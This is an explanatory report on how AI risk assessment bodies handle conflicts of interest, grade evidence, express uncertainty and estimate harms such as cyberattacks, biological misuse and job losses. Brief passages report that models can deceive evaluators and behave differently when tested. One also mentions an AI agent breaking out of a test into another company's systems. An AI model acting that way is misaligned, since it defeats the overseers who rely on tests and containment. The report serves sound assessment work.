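The IPCC worked for more than twenty years without a conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors, and began to write one only after a public controversy. Its 2007 report contained an incorrect statement about the melting of Himalayan glaciers. *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010), from the American broadcaster PBS, describes the scrutiny that followed. After the error became widely known, the IPCC took more than a month to issue an official statement, which did not say whether there had been an error.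 Critics also questioned whether its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, should be advising energy companies and sitting on their boards. Pachauri said he had been cleared and had given away all the money he received.

In March 2010, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee of twelve under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, reported in August. It did not investigate the claims about Pachauri, which were outside its remit, but it found that the IPCC had no rules for judging them. Only the secretariat's staff had an ethics code, because they were employees of UN agencies.

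The InterAcademy Council recommended a rigorous policy for everyone directly involved in preparing the reports, including the chair. It pointed to the US National Research Council, which already had such a policy. It also recommended that each chair serve for only one assessment, because the two terms then allowed could total twelve years.

Governments adopted the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* in May 2011 and the procedures for applying it that November. The policy distinguishes conflict of interest from bias. A person has a conflict of interest if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. A strong opinion alone is a bias, which the IPCC handles by putting people with other opinions on the same team.

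A candidate for the Bureau submits a disclosure form before the election. A committee examines it, and a candidate whose conflict of interest cannot be resolved is not allowed to stand. Prospective authors send their forms to the Bureau of their working group. A person can resolve a conflict by selling shares, for example, or by staying out of the discussions it affects. The committee may make an exception for an author whose contribution is unique, but it must then publish the conflict and its reasons for tolerating it. Everyone reports changes once a year.

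The system has weaknesses. Apart from two legal experts from UN agencies, the committee is made up of the IPCC's own elected leaders, who rule on their colleagues. The forms are confidential, so outsiders have to trust the committee's judgement. Still, the IPCC has a committee responsible for ruling on conflicts of interest. The UN Panel began with a duty to disclose, which the IPCC lacked in its early decades, but the Panel's founding resolution does not provide for such a committee. Setting one up would be easier before a controversy than during one.

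### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke reports in his Council on Foreign Relations article that four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, and that critics have accused some of these companies of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. The limit of two members per affiliation does not stop the industry from holding four seats, since it applies to each company separately. The limit on nationality does not stop this either. According to AP, the two Americans on the Panel are a university professor and a retired one, so the four company employees must all hold seats under other nationalities.

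The IPCC counts employment as a financial interest, which could be a conflict depending on the subject. A Panel member who works for an AI developer has little to gain from a finding about crop disease in Senegal. But when the Panel judges whether developers' safeguards work, that member is helping to assess their own employer, and the finding might affect the value of shares they own. Under rules like the IPCC's, the member could contribute to the work on crop disease and stay out of the work on safeguards.

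The case for including people from AI companies on the Panel is that they have knowledge others lack. An engineer who has trained a frontier model can explain to colleagues why an impressive test result means little, or which safeguard fails when thousands of agents run at once. Developers also hold much of the test data, and a member from a company may know which data to ask for.

The International AI Safety Report gets some of the AI companies' knowledge through industry reviewers. None of its 33 writers lists an AI company as an employer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition, and the writers could reject their comments. This arrangement is better for judging the companies' own safeguards, because the companies can point out mistakes without helping to make the decision. It is less useful when the writers know too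 little to recognise a self-serving comment.

Excluding company employees would not remove the industry's influence. Bommasani, one of the report's writers, notes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, depends heavily on the industry for funding and has people from companies in its leadership. Many professors work in a field with these ties to industry. The IPCC's disclosure rules cover consulting and private research funding as well as employment, and a policy for AI experts would need to cover all three.

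### Money and secretariats

The General Assembly set up the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without giving it new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support the work "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The Panel's July report names four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them.

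Publishing the donors' names lets readers look for findings that favour a donor, although the acknowledgement gives no amounts. No known facts suggest that a donor has interfered. Dependence on a few donors is probably the greater danger, since a body with four donors would be in trouble if two of them lost interest. Money from the regular UN budget might be steadier, but member states negotiate that budget, and a government hostile to the Panel could use the negotiations against it.

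The secretariat is a separate concern. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds, and sometimes give governments self-interested advice. Member states therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and were unwilling to let the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat. The office coordinates it anyway, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. All three bodies had also reviewed the applications.

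The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, though it may give "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it. Readers cannot easily tell where support ends and direction begins. UN offices would benefit from a UN-based platform for talks, which the experts view favourably. The experts may well have reached that view by themselves, but the Panel would be in a stronger position if its secretariat had no stake in the answer.

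The other two bodies depend on particular governments for their staff. Nine of the 14 people in the International AI Safety Report's secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other five work at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The British state owns the report's copyright.

When the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC in 2010, two scientists led each working group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A support unit of five to ten people assisted them, and one co-chair's country paid for it. Only developed countries had been willing to pay. The reviewers observed that the co-chair whose country paid usually had a particularly strong voice in the group.

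### One scientist at the head of both AI bodies

Like Bengio, UN Panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf worked on the International AI Safety Report, as senior advisers to the 2026 edition. The overlap has advantages, since few people have led an international assessment of AI and a chair who knows both bodies can keep them from duplicating work.

The drawback is that governments may treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation. If Bengio overestimates or underestimates how quickly AI agents will become dangerous, the same mistake could enter both. The UN Panel has more protection against this because he works with a co-chair and 38 other colleagues on it.

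The IPCC distinguishes bias from conflict of interest, and strong views about AI risk count as bias, which other members can balance. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Under the IPCC's rules he would have to disclose this post, but it would not necessarily be a conflict.

The research that the UN Panel has to weigh includes the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The InterAcademy Council advised the IPCC to consider how far its authors would be reviewing their own work. On the same principle, someone other than Bengio should lead when the Panel decides how much weight to give that report.

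### Frontier expertise and breadth

The United States and China together hold 10% of the seats on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, far below their share of AI development. According to estimates the Panel cites, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

People who want more frontier specialists can argue that an assessment is useless if the people writing it misunderstand the technology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about estimating the risks of advanced AI. Participants noted that specialists in a field such as cybersecurity are scarce, and that those who also know enough about AI development are rarer still. They considered both kinds of knowledge necessary for meaningful estimates. A panel that fills its seats by region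 may end up with very few people who have both.

One reply is that the Panel can consult outside experts informally without giving every specialist a seat. Another is that knowledge of how AI systems work in practice is likely to spread, as Jackson and colleagues themselves expect. If it does, the shortage is a reason to invite more advice for a few years, but only a weak one for letting two countries dominate a body that reports to 193 countries.

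Supporters of geographic breadth argue that governments are more likely to accept an unwelcome finding from a panel that includes people from countries like their own. They also argue that experts from different places notice different failures, such as mobile-money scams in East Africa. The second argument is stronger because it would hold even if no government cared about representation.

Breadth also has drawbacks. The Panel's 40 seats have to cover every region and discipline, so only one or two members may be able to check a difficult technical claim, and the others have to trust them. Nationality is also a poor measure of perspective, as the four company employees show. A member may be a citizen of one country but have spent a whole career at companies or universities in another.

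For preparedness, the right balance depends on the question. Judging whether a safeguard would stop a capable agent takes people who have built or attacked such systems, and most of them work in a few places. But every country has people who have run hospitals, and their experience is needed to judge whether a hospital could keep treating patients after an attack. The General Assembly asked for expertise "in artificial intelligence and related fields", so the UN's reviewers had little reason to look for emergency planners or bank fraud investigators. If governments ask the Panel to assess preparedness, it will need to bring in more such people, at least as outside advisers.

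## Gathering evidence and stating its certainty

Experts assessing advanced AI have too many papers to review, but little information on basic questions such as what people use AI models for. The NeurIPS conference alone received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, according to Bommasani. An assessment body needs a procedure that stops its members from writing mostly about whatever is easiest to find.

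### Turning a worry into a question

A health minister might ask whether AI agents are a danger to hospitals. No study could answer this question because it doesn't specify an attacker, an AI system or a kind of harm. Experts must first narrow it, for example to whether someone with no training in hacking could use an AI agent on sale today to lock a hospital out of its patient records. They then search for evidence, decide which kinds of source to include, grade each source, combine those that address the same point, and state how certain the answer is.

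A fixed question keeps the assessment focused. Jackson and colleagues observe that estimates of AI risk tend to follow the available data instead of the causes of harm. In the hospital case, assessors would find many scores on hacking tests and far fewer studies of how quickly hospital staff notice an intruder. Without the minister's question in front of them, they might answer a question about test scores instead.

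The experts should also record the databases, languages and dates their search covered, so that others can repeat it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that studies of AI's effects come mostly from rich, English-language settings, and that economic studies favour large firms and formal work. Searching only in English would add to this bias. If an English-only search finds no studies of clinics in Malawi, the experts can report that, but they can't conclude that the clinics have had no trouble.

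### What to admit beyond peer-reviewed papers

In peer review, other researchers check a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. An assessment that used only peer-reviewed papers would exclude most of what developers, government institutes and incident databases produce. Many of the papers it did use would describe models that companies had already replaced.

The International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed. Its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and its openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views, as Bommasani explained of the 2025 edition. Openness is a good criterion because readers can check it. Impact is more doubtful, since a startling claim from a famous company attracts attention whether or not it is true. The 2026 edition helps readers by marking many references from AI companies with an asterisk,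 but a well-known 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which OpenAI staff wrote and NeurIPS published, has none.

Medicine has a stricter tradition of rating evidence. Public health bodies often use GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence for a conclusion on four levels, from high to very low. Randomised trials start at the top and observational studies start lower. Reviewers then lower the rating for faults such as bias, inconsistent results or indirectness (when a study examined a different question).

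Assessors of AI risk cannot rely on the same starting levels because they have few randomised trials, and nobody will run one on catastrophic attacks. But the trials that do exist can provide evidence that other sources lack. The UN Panel describes one in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but worse in a later assessment. A company's usage data might have shown only the improvement during practice.

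GRADE's reasons for marking evidence down are easier to adopt. For the minister's question, a multiple-choice quiz about computer security is very indirect evidence, and an attack on a simulated hospital network is less so. A real break-in is direct evidence, but it may be a single case. The same source can therefore deserve a high grade for one question and a low grade for another. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models that omit many scenarios and so probably underestimate the danger. Such a model may be good enough for deciding which defences to build first, but not for certifying that a system is safe.

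### Who controls each kind of evidence

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. The card can contain results that nobody outside the company could have obtained. But if the card omits a test, readers can't tell whether the company never ran it or disliked the result. Some developers now hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but the UN Panel notes that they define these thresholds themselves.

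A developer may gain from understating a danger that could lead to regulation or overstating a capability that could attract customers. The UN Panel warns of "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about what AI can do, and considers the problem particularly acute when companies publicly attribute layoffs to AI. For each claim, assessors should ask whether the person making it would benefit from overstating or understating the facts.

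A company's claims about its own AI model are more credible when outside evidence supports them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic has an interest in promoting its model, although outside specialists can examine a flaw in public code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also published figures on its own software. According to the UN Panel, Mozilla's security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models. Mozilla has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser, so its figures make Anthropic's account considerably more credible.

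Government institutes and independent laboratories have no model to sell, but they depend on developers for access. For example, one method uses a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest, but outsiders can apply it to a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than usual. Institutes can make their tests more realistic. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop welcomed the UK AI Security Institute's "cyber ranges", simulated networks for AI agents to attack.

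Testers also use red-teaming, in which they act as attackers and look for weaknesses that standard tests don't cover. Bengio and colleagues report that the results vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. If a team finds nothing, that is only weak evidence of safety, especially if the team had little time or access.

Incident reports record harm outside the laboratory. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, and EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. But an incident is reported only if somebody notices it, recognises AI's part in it and chooses to report it. Jackson and colleagues point out that the common registers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of damage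 also vary widely between sources.

A count of incidents is a minimum, because it includes only the ones people find. Researchers identified 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in the year to July 2024, according to the UN Panel. A higher count the following year could mean that there were more deepfakes or that more people were looking for them.

A count also doesn't show how much harm AI has added. To estimate that, researchers need to know how many attacks would have succeeded without AI, and attacks made without it become harder to find as criminals start using it routinely. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may have to recruit participants and measure how much AI helps them.

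### What a test score can support

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, are the most plentiful evidence of what AI can do. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, according to the UN Panel.

Besides developers' control of the tests, tests that have become too easy and models that recognise when they are being tested, the Panel lists three obstacles to measuring AI:

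- Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training.
- Models can deceive the people who evaluate them.
- Agents use tools, work for long periods and interact with other agents, so they can fail in ways that a short test of one model misses.

Assessors need to know in which direction each obstacle distorts the result. A model that has memorised the answers scores too high. Scores can also overstate how useful a model is because real work is messier than a test, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". A high score on a public quiz is therefore weak evidence that a model will be useful at work. But a model that recognises it is being tested may appear safer or less capable than it is, so a low score on a test of dangerous skills is weak evidence that it is harmless. Actual success is more convincing, because an agent that breaks into a realistic network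 it has never seen before has shown that it can, whatever it scores elsewhere.

Test makers have some remedies, such as keeping questions private and building environments where a model has to carry out a task instead of answering questions about it. These environments cost more, and the UN Panel finds that few organisations have invested enough in them. Some tests also contain mistakes. The Panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released an update, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

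A test can also become too easy to measure the most capable AI systems, as one did in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and then has AI agents attempt them. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months after 3.7 Sonnet. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and a very capable agent fails too few of them. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

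An assessor may conclude from this that, under test conditions, the model succeeded roughly half the time on software tasks that take a person about two working days. The assessor cannot tell from this result whether the true horizon is 20 hours or 60, and so cannot conclude that the model is below a danger threshold of 40 hours or say whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

It also does not show that the agent can be left alone with two days' work. Using research from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, even though METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than five hours. An assessment that quotes a time horizon should also give the success rate. The UN Panel reproduced METR's trend in July and wrote that agents would soon complete tasks of days or weeks if it continued, but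 did not mention the 16-hour limit. That projection may prove right, but METR's current tasks cannot confirm it.

### Combining sources without counting them twice

Sources that agree may rest on the same evidence. For example, the UN Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its statement that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A minister who reads this in both places has read the same argument twice. Assessors have to trace each claim to its data and count only independent lines of evidence.

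Independence also matters in estimating the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose an agent has to enter a hospital's network, avoid detection and lock the records, and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step. If the steps are independent, it has a 12.5% chance of completing all three. But if all three depend on the same skill, an agent that manages the first will probably manage the rest, and its chance of completing all three could approach 50%.

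Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume their uncertain quantities are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Correcting it is difficult because a model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be related. A simple model may therefore be more trustworthy than a detailed one.

Assessors can vary each uncertain number in a risk model and report which ones change the result. This shows where better data would help most, but not whether the model is right. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but assessors have no such records for AI risk models because the catastrophes those models describe have not happened.

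### The IPCC's words for certainty

After the experts combine the evidence, they have to tell readers how sure they are. The IPCC does this with calibrated language, which gives fixed meanings to words for confidence and probability. Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report on Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties*. The rules distinguish how well founded a finding is from how probable an outcome is.

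Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then express their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises as evidence and agreement improve, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, so authors have to explain their choice. When the evidence is too thin for a confidence level, they report only the two ratings.

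A separate scale covers the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the more precise term if they can justify it. The guidance also allows a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. Authors normally use the probability scale only when they have high confidence in the finding. Confidence is different from probability. For example, an expert can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads.

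The InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC, from the same year, showed why such rules matter. It found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute.

Fixed definitions of probability terms do not ensure that readers understand them as intended. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested this with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. Some saw the original sentences, and others saw versions with the numerical range next to each term.

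People took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Most took "very likely", which means at least 90%, to mean something nearer 70%. Adding the numbers brought people's estimates closer to the definitions and helped them tell the terms apart, though it did not remove the error. The pattern was similar across countries and languages. An AI assessment body that adopts such a scale should therefore print the numbers in the sentence itself, not only in an annex.

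### Two AI claims on the grid

The claim that leading AI models can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software rates highly on the IPCC's grid. Anthropic's reports and Mozilla's figures support it directly. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark that asks agents to reproduce known flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year, according to the UN Panel. CyberGym is less direct evidence, because reproducing a known flaw is a different task from finding a new one. But different organisations reached compatible results using different methods, so the evidence is robust, agreement is high and an assessor can express high confidence.

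That rating applies only to the claim as worded. It does not cover whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, which Bengio and colleagues call uncertain.

The claim that AI is reducing employment among young workers is disputed. The UN Panel cites a decline of roughly 15% in the United States, but the Danish data show almost no effect. A newer American paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), gives a larger estimate, with employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. This does not explain the Danish result, and companies' habit of blaming AI for layoffs makes the cause harder to establish.

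The evidence for this general claim is perhaps medium and agreement is low, so confidence in it should be low. Averaging the American and Danish results into a decline of 7 or 8% would be a mistake, because neither country's data show a decline of that size. The assessor could express more confidence in the narrower finding of a decline among young Americans in exposed occupations, and separately rate the claim that AI caused it.

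The UN Panel's July report has no scale of this kind. The Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including effects on the labour market. The list is useful, but readers still cannot rank the certainty of everything else in the report. For example, the Panel warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which a reader could take to mean a probability of 1% or 50%.

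The summary and introduction of the 2026 International AI Safety Report do not define a scale either. The report separates risks supported by robust empirical evidence from those supported by modelling, laboratory studies and theory. But it also calls a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration before 2030 all "plausible", without indicating in that passage which is most likely.

Both bodies could adopt the grid of evidence and agreement fairly easily. Probability terms would be harder to justify for rare and extreme events, which have no record of past frequencies. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested combining several weak sources to estimate a risk's probability to at least an order of magnitude. An assessor might then be able to report that a risk is closer to one in a hundred than to one in ten thousand.

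### Asking experts for numbers

When tests and incident records cannot answer a question, assessors can turn to expert elicitation, a formal way of collecting experts' estimates. A facilitator gives everyone the same evidence and a precisely worded question, such as how likely it is that an AI agent will lock a hospital's records within a year. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the range they consider possible before any discussion because, as the IPCC's guidance warns, groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The experts then compare reasons and may revise their numbers. In the Delphi method, they do this through a series of questionnaires.

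Elicitation cannot make up for a lack of evidence. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or incidents to calibrate them. Experienced forecasters are easier to find than specialists and sometimes do as well, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much an AI model would help with one technical step in a cyberattack.

Some researchers have also asked language models to simulate experts. This is cheap, and Jackson and colleagues cite work in which the simulated experts' estimates correlated closely with those of real experts. But this method uses AI to assess the dangers of AI, and the answers reflect the training data. Human experts also disagree on these questions, so matching their estimates does not prove that the simulated ones are accurate. An assessment body could use simulated experts to find badly worded questions, but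 should not count their answers alongside those of people.

### Reporting a split

Suppose five of ten experts put the chance of the hospital attack at 5% and the other five put it at 65%. The average is 35%, which none of them believes. A minister who sees only the average would prepare for a moderate risk, although the experts disagree about whether the risk is small or large. The assessors should report both estimates, each group's reasons, and what new evidence would change their minds.

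The UN Panel describes a similar exercise for the economy, in which economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and forecasters estimated how AI would affect productivity in the United States. The median estimate was about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. The vast majority of the disagreement remained even when experts considered the same pace of AI progress, because they disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI. A government that wants to narrow the range of estimates should therefore study labour markets, which it could not have known from the median alone.

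The survey also shows why experts need a precise question. The UN Panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity in its main text, but as productivity growth in a footnote, which would include gains from other sources. Readers need to know which one the experts were estimating before comparing the figure with other forecasts.

There is a case for averaging estimates. Weather forecasters combine several models, giving more weight to those with a better record, and the combined forecast is often more reliable. Jackson and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI risk. Assessors of AI catastrophes have no record of accuracy from which to set the weights, though, unlike weather forecasters, who soon find out which model was right. They can still publish an average if they show the separate estimates beside it.

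People who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on what to do about it. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two models that produce very different estimates of annual damage but rank interventions in the same order. In the hospital case, both groups of experts might think offline backups would reduce the danger more than staff training. The assessors should report that agreement separately, because the minister can use it without knowing whether 5% or 65% is closer to the truth.

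## Assessing impacts

An AI capability does harm only if people obtain the system and use it in a damaging way, and those affected cannot withstand the result. Assessors need evidence about each of these conditions, but much of the published research covers only what a model can do in a test.

### From capability to harm

The chain from capability to harm has six links. *Capability* is what a system can do. *Access* is who can obtain it, at what price and with which safeguards. *Use* is what people do with it, how often and how skilfully. *Exposure* is which people and institutions the effects can reach, and *vulnerability* is how badly they would suffer if exposed. *Harm* is the damage that follows.

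The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a similar chain for the economy, from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. It points out that high costs, uncertain returns and resistance to change can delay adoption long after a company gains access. This chain works well for assessing productivity, but AI can also harm people when neither they nor anyone in their country has adopted it. An assessment of harm therefore also needs to consider exposure and vulnerability, as work on disasters and climate has long done.

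Medical advice shows how little a test score reveals about the later links. Leading models can pass medical exams, according to Bengio and colleagues. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. But in one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Multiplying these figures would not give the number of people harmed, because the study's questions may differ from the ones people usually ask, and many users ignore the answer or check it with a doctor.

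Some people are also more vulnerable than others. The UN Panel reports that machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A patient in a clinic that relies on such a translation is in much more danger than one whose doctor can read the original, even though the model's exam score is the same in both cases.

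Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. In a cyberattack, AI can make each step more likely to succeed, let attackers try more often, help novices take part, or make the steps easier to coordinate. A new model that scores no higher than the last one but costs a tenth as much could still increase the harm, because more people could afford to use it all day.

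### Three kinds of impact and the methods that suit them

Assessors can observe some impacts directly and infer others from tests. For a few of the most serious, they have only scenarios.

| Kind of impact | Example | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed harm | Fraud with cloned voices | Monitoring, incident counts and comparison with unaffected groups | Misses unreported cases and often leaves AI's share unclear |
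| Risk inferred from tests | Novices using AI to attack hospitals | Causal risk model | Depends on links that nobody has measured |
| Scenario without precedent | Permanent loss of control over a highly capable AI system | Structured scenarios | Describes what could happen, but not how probable it is |

A causal risk model follows one scenario from its cause to the damage and puts a number on each step. In a method that Jackson and colleagues describe, researchers first estimate the risk without AI from historical data, then estimate how much AI changes each number. Suppose that criminals try to lock hospital records 200 times a year and succeed in 2% of attempts, so four attacks succeed. If AI raised the number of attempts to 300 and the success rate to 4%, the two increases would multiply, tripling the number of successful attacks to twelve. At €5 million per successful attack, annual damage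 would rise from €20 million to €60 million.

Structured scenarios are useful when nobody can supply such numbers. Assessors describe several futures, list what would have to be true for each to happen, and look for early signs of it. Bengio and colleagues use four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. A government can check whether its plans would work in all four without knowing which is most likely.

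An impact can move from one row of the table to another. Before the summer of 2026, an AI agent breaking out of a test and into another company's systems was a scenario. After the Hugging Face breach, it was an observed event, though permanent loss of control remains a scenario.

### Biological misuse

The evidence on biological misuse is strongest for the first link, capability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with little or no experience of complex biological work spent up to 13 hours on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. With help from AI models, they did better than experts on several tests. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

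Laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement, which are harder to get from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence.

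Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial in a secondary analysis. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest reduction, no effect and a substantial increase. Participants with AI tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

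Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed even with eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, which is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make a typical student capable of the whole sequence. It is weaker evidence about the threat, because an attack requires only one person to succeed. The trial was also too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

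The trial's result neither confirms nor rules out the risk from the models of late 2026, which are more capable than those the participants used. People may also have become better at using AI since the trial, in which 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

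Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. The researchers had also switched off safeguards that members of the public face. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published, so an assessor should report the 2025 result with its date and express low confidence in any estimate for current models.

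The trial changes how much weight earlier evidence deserves. Bengio and colleagues wrote that controlled studies and benchmarks suggested AI could help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed. This larger trial found a smaller and less certain effect. It also showed that experts can misjudge the links they are asked to estimate. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both how well novices would do on their own and how much AI would help them.

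Even a perfect trial of novices would leave other questions open. Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unresolved whether AI mainly helps novices or makes trained biologists more efficient. Exposure is easier to judge. Fournier-Tombs's point in The Global Observatory about countries that use little AI holds for harms that come from a country's own use, such as bad advice from chatbots, but a pathogen can spread to a country where hardly anyone uses AI. How much harm it does there depends on disease surveillance, hospitals and other defences.

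### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

Researchers can observe changes in employment directly, because countries keep records of jobs and wages. But they have difficulty determining how much of a change AI caused.

The two American estimates of how far employment has fallen behind among young workers in exposed occupations come from the same three economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They put the figure at about 15% in the study that the UN Panel cites and 19% in their August 2026 paper. Assessors should therefore count the two papers as one line of evidence. The larger figure may mean that the effect is growing, but it doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. The near-zero Danish result comes from a 2025 working paper by Humlum and Vestergaard.

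Differences in method could explain part of the contrast. The American figure covers a narrow group, and a sharp fall there can have little effect on a national total. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of all workers, a 15% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by 0.3%. This would fit the summary by Bengio and colleagues, who report no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

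The American figure is also relative to a comparison group. If employment fell by 5% in exposed jobs and grew by 12% in other jobs, the exposed group would end up about 15% behind, which a reader might easily take to mean that 15% of the exposed jobs had disappeared. Researchers can also define exposure by occupation or by whether people at a workplace actually use AI, and the two definitions will cover different workers. Timing may matter as well, since the Danish paper appeared more than a year before the latest American one.

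The UN Panel plausibly attributes the difference between Denmark and the United States to their institutions, but the comparison does not show which institutions matter. Stronger job protection is unlikely to be the reason, because Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily by European standards. Danish companies may have adopted AI differently or trained their staff to work with it, or American companies may have cut junior hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

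Researchers could test these explanations by following workers of the same age and occupation over the same months in both countries, using one definition of exposure to AI. If the contrast between the countries disappeared, differences in method would explain most of it. If it remained, researchers could compare companies that use AI with similar companies that don't, and then look at training, wage bargaining and hiring rules.

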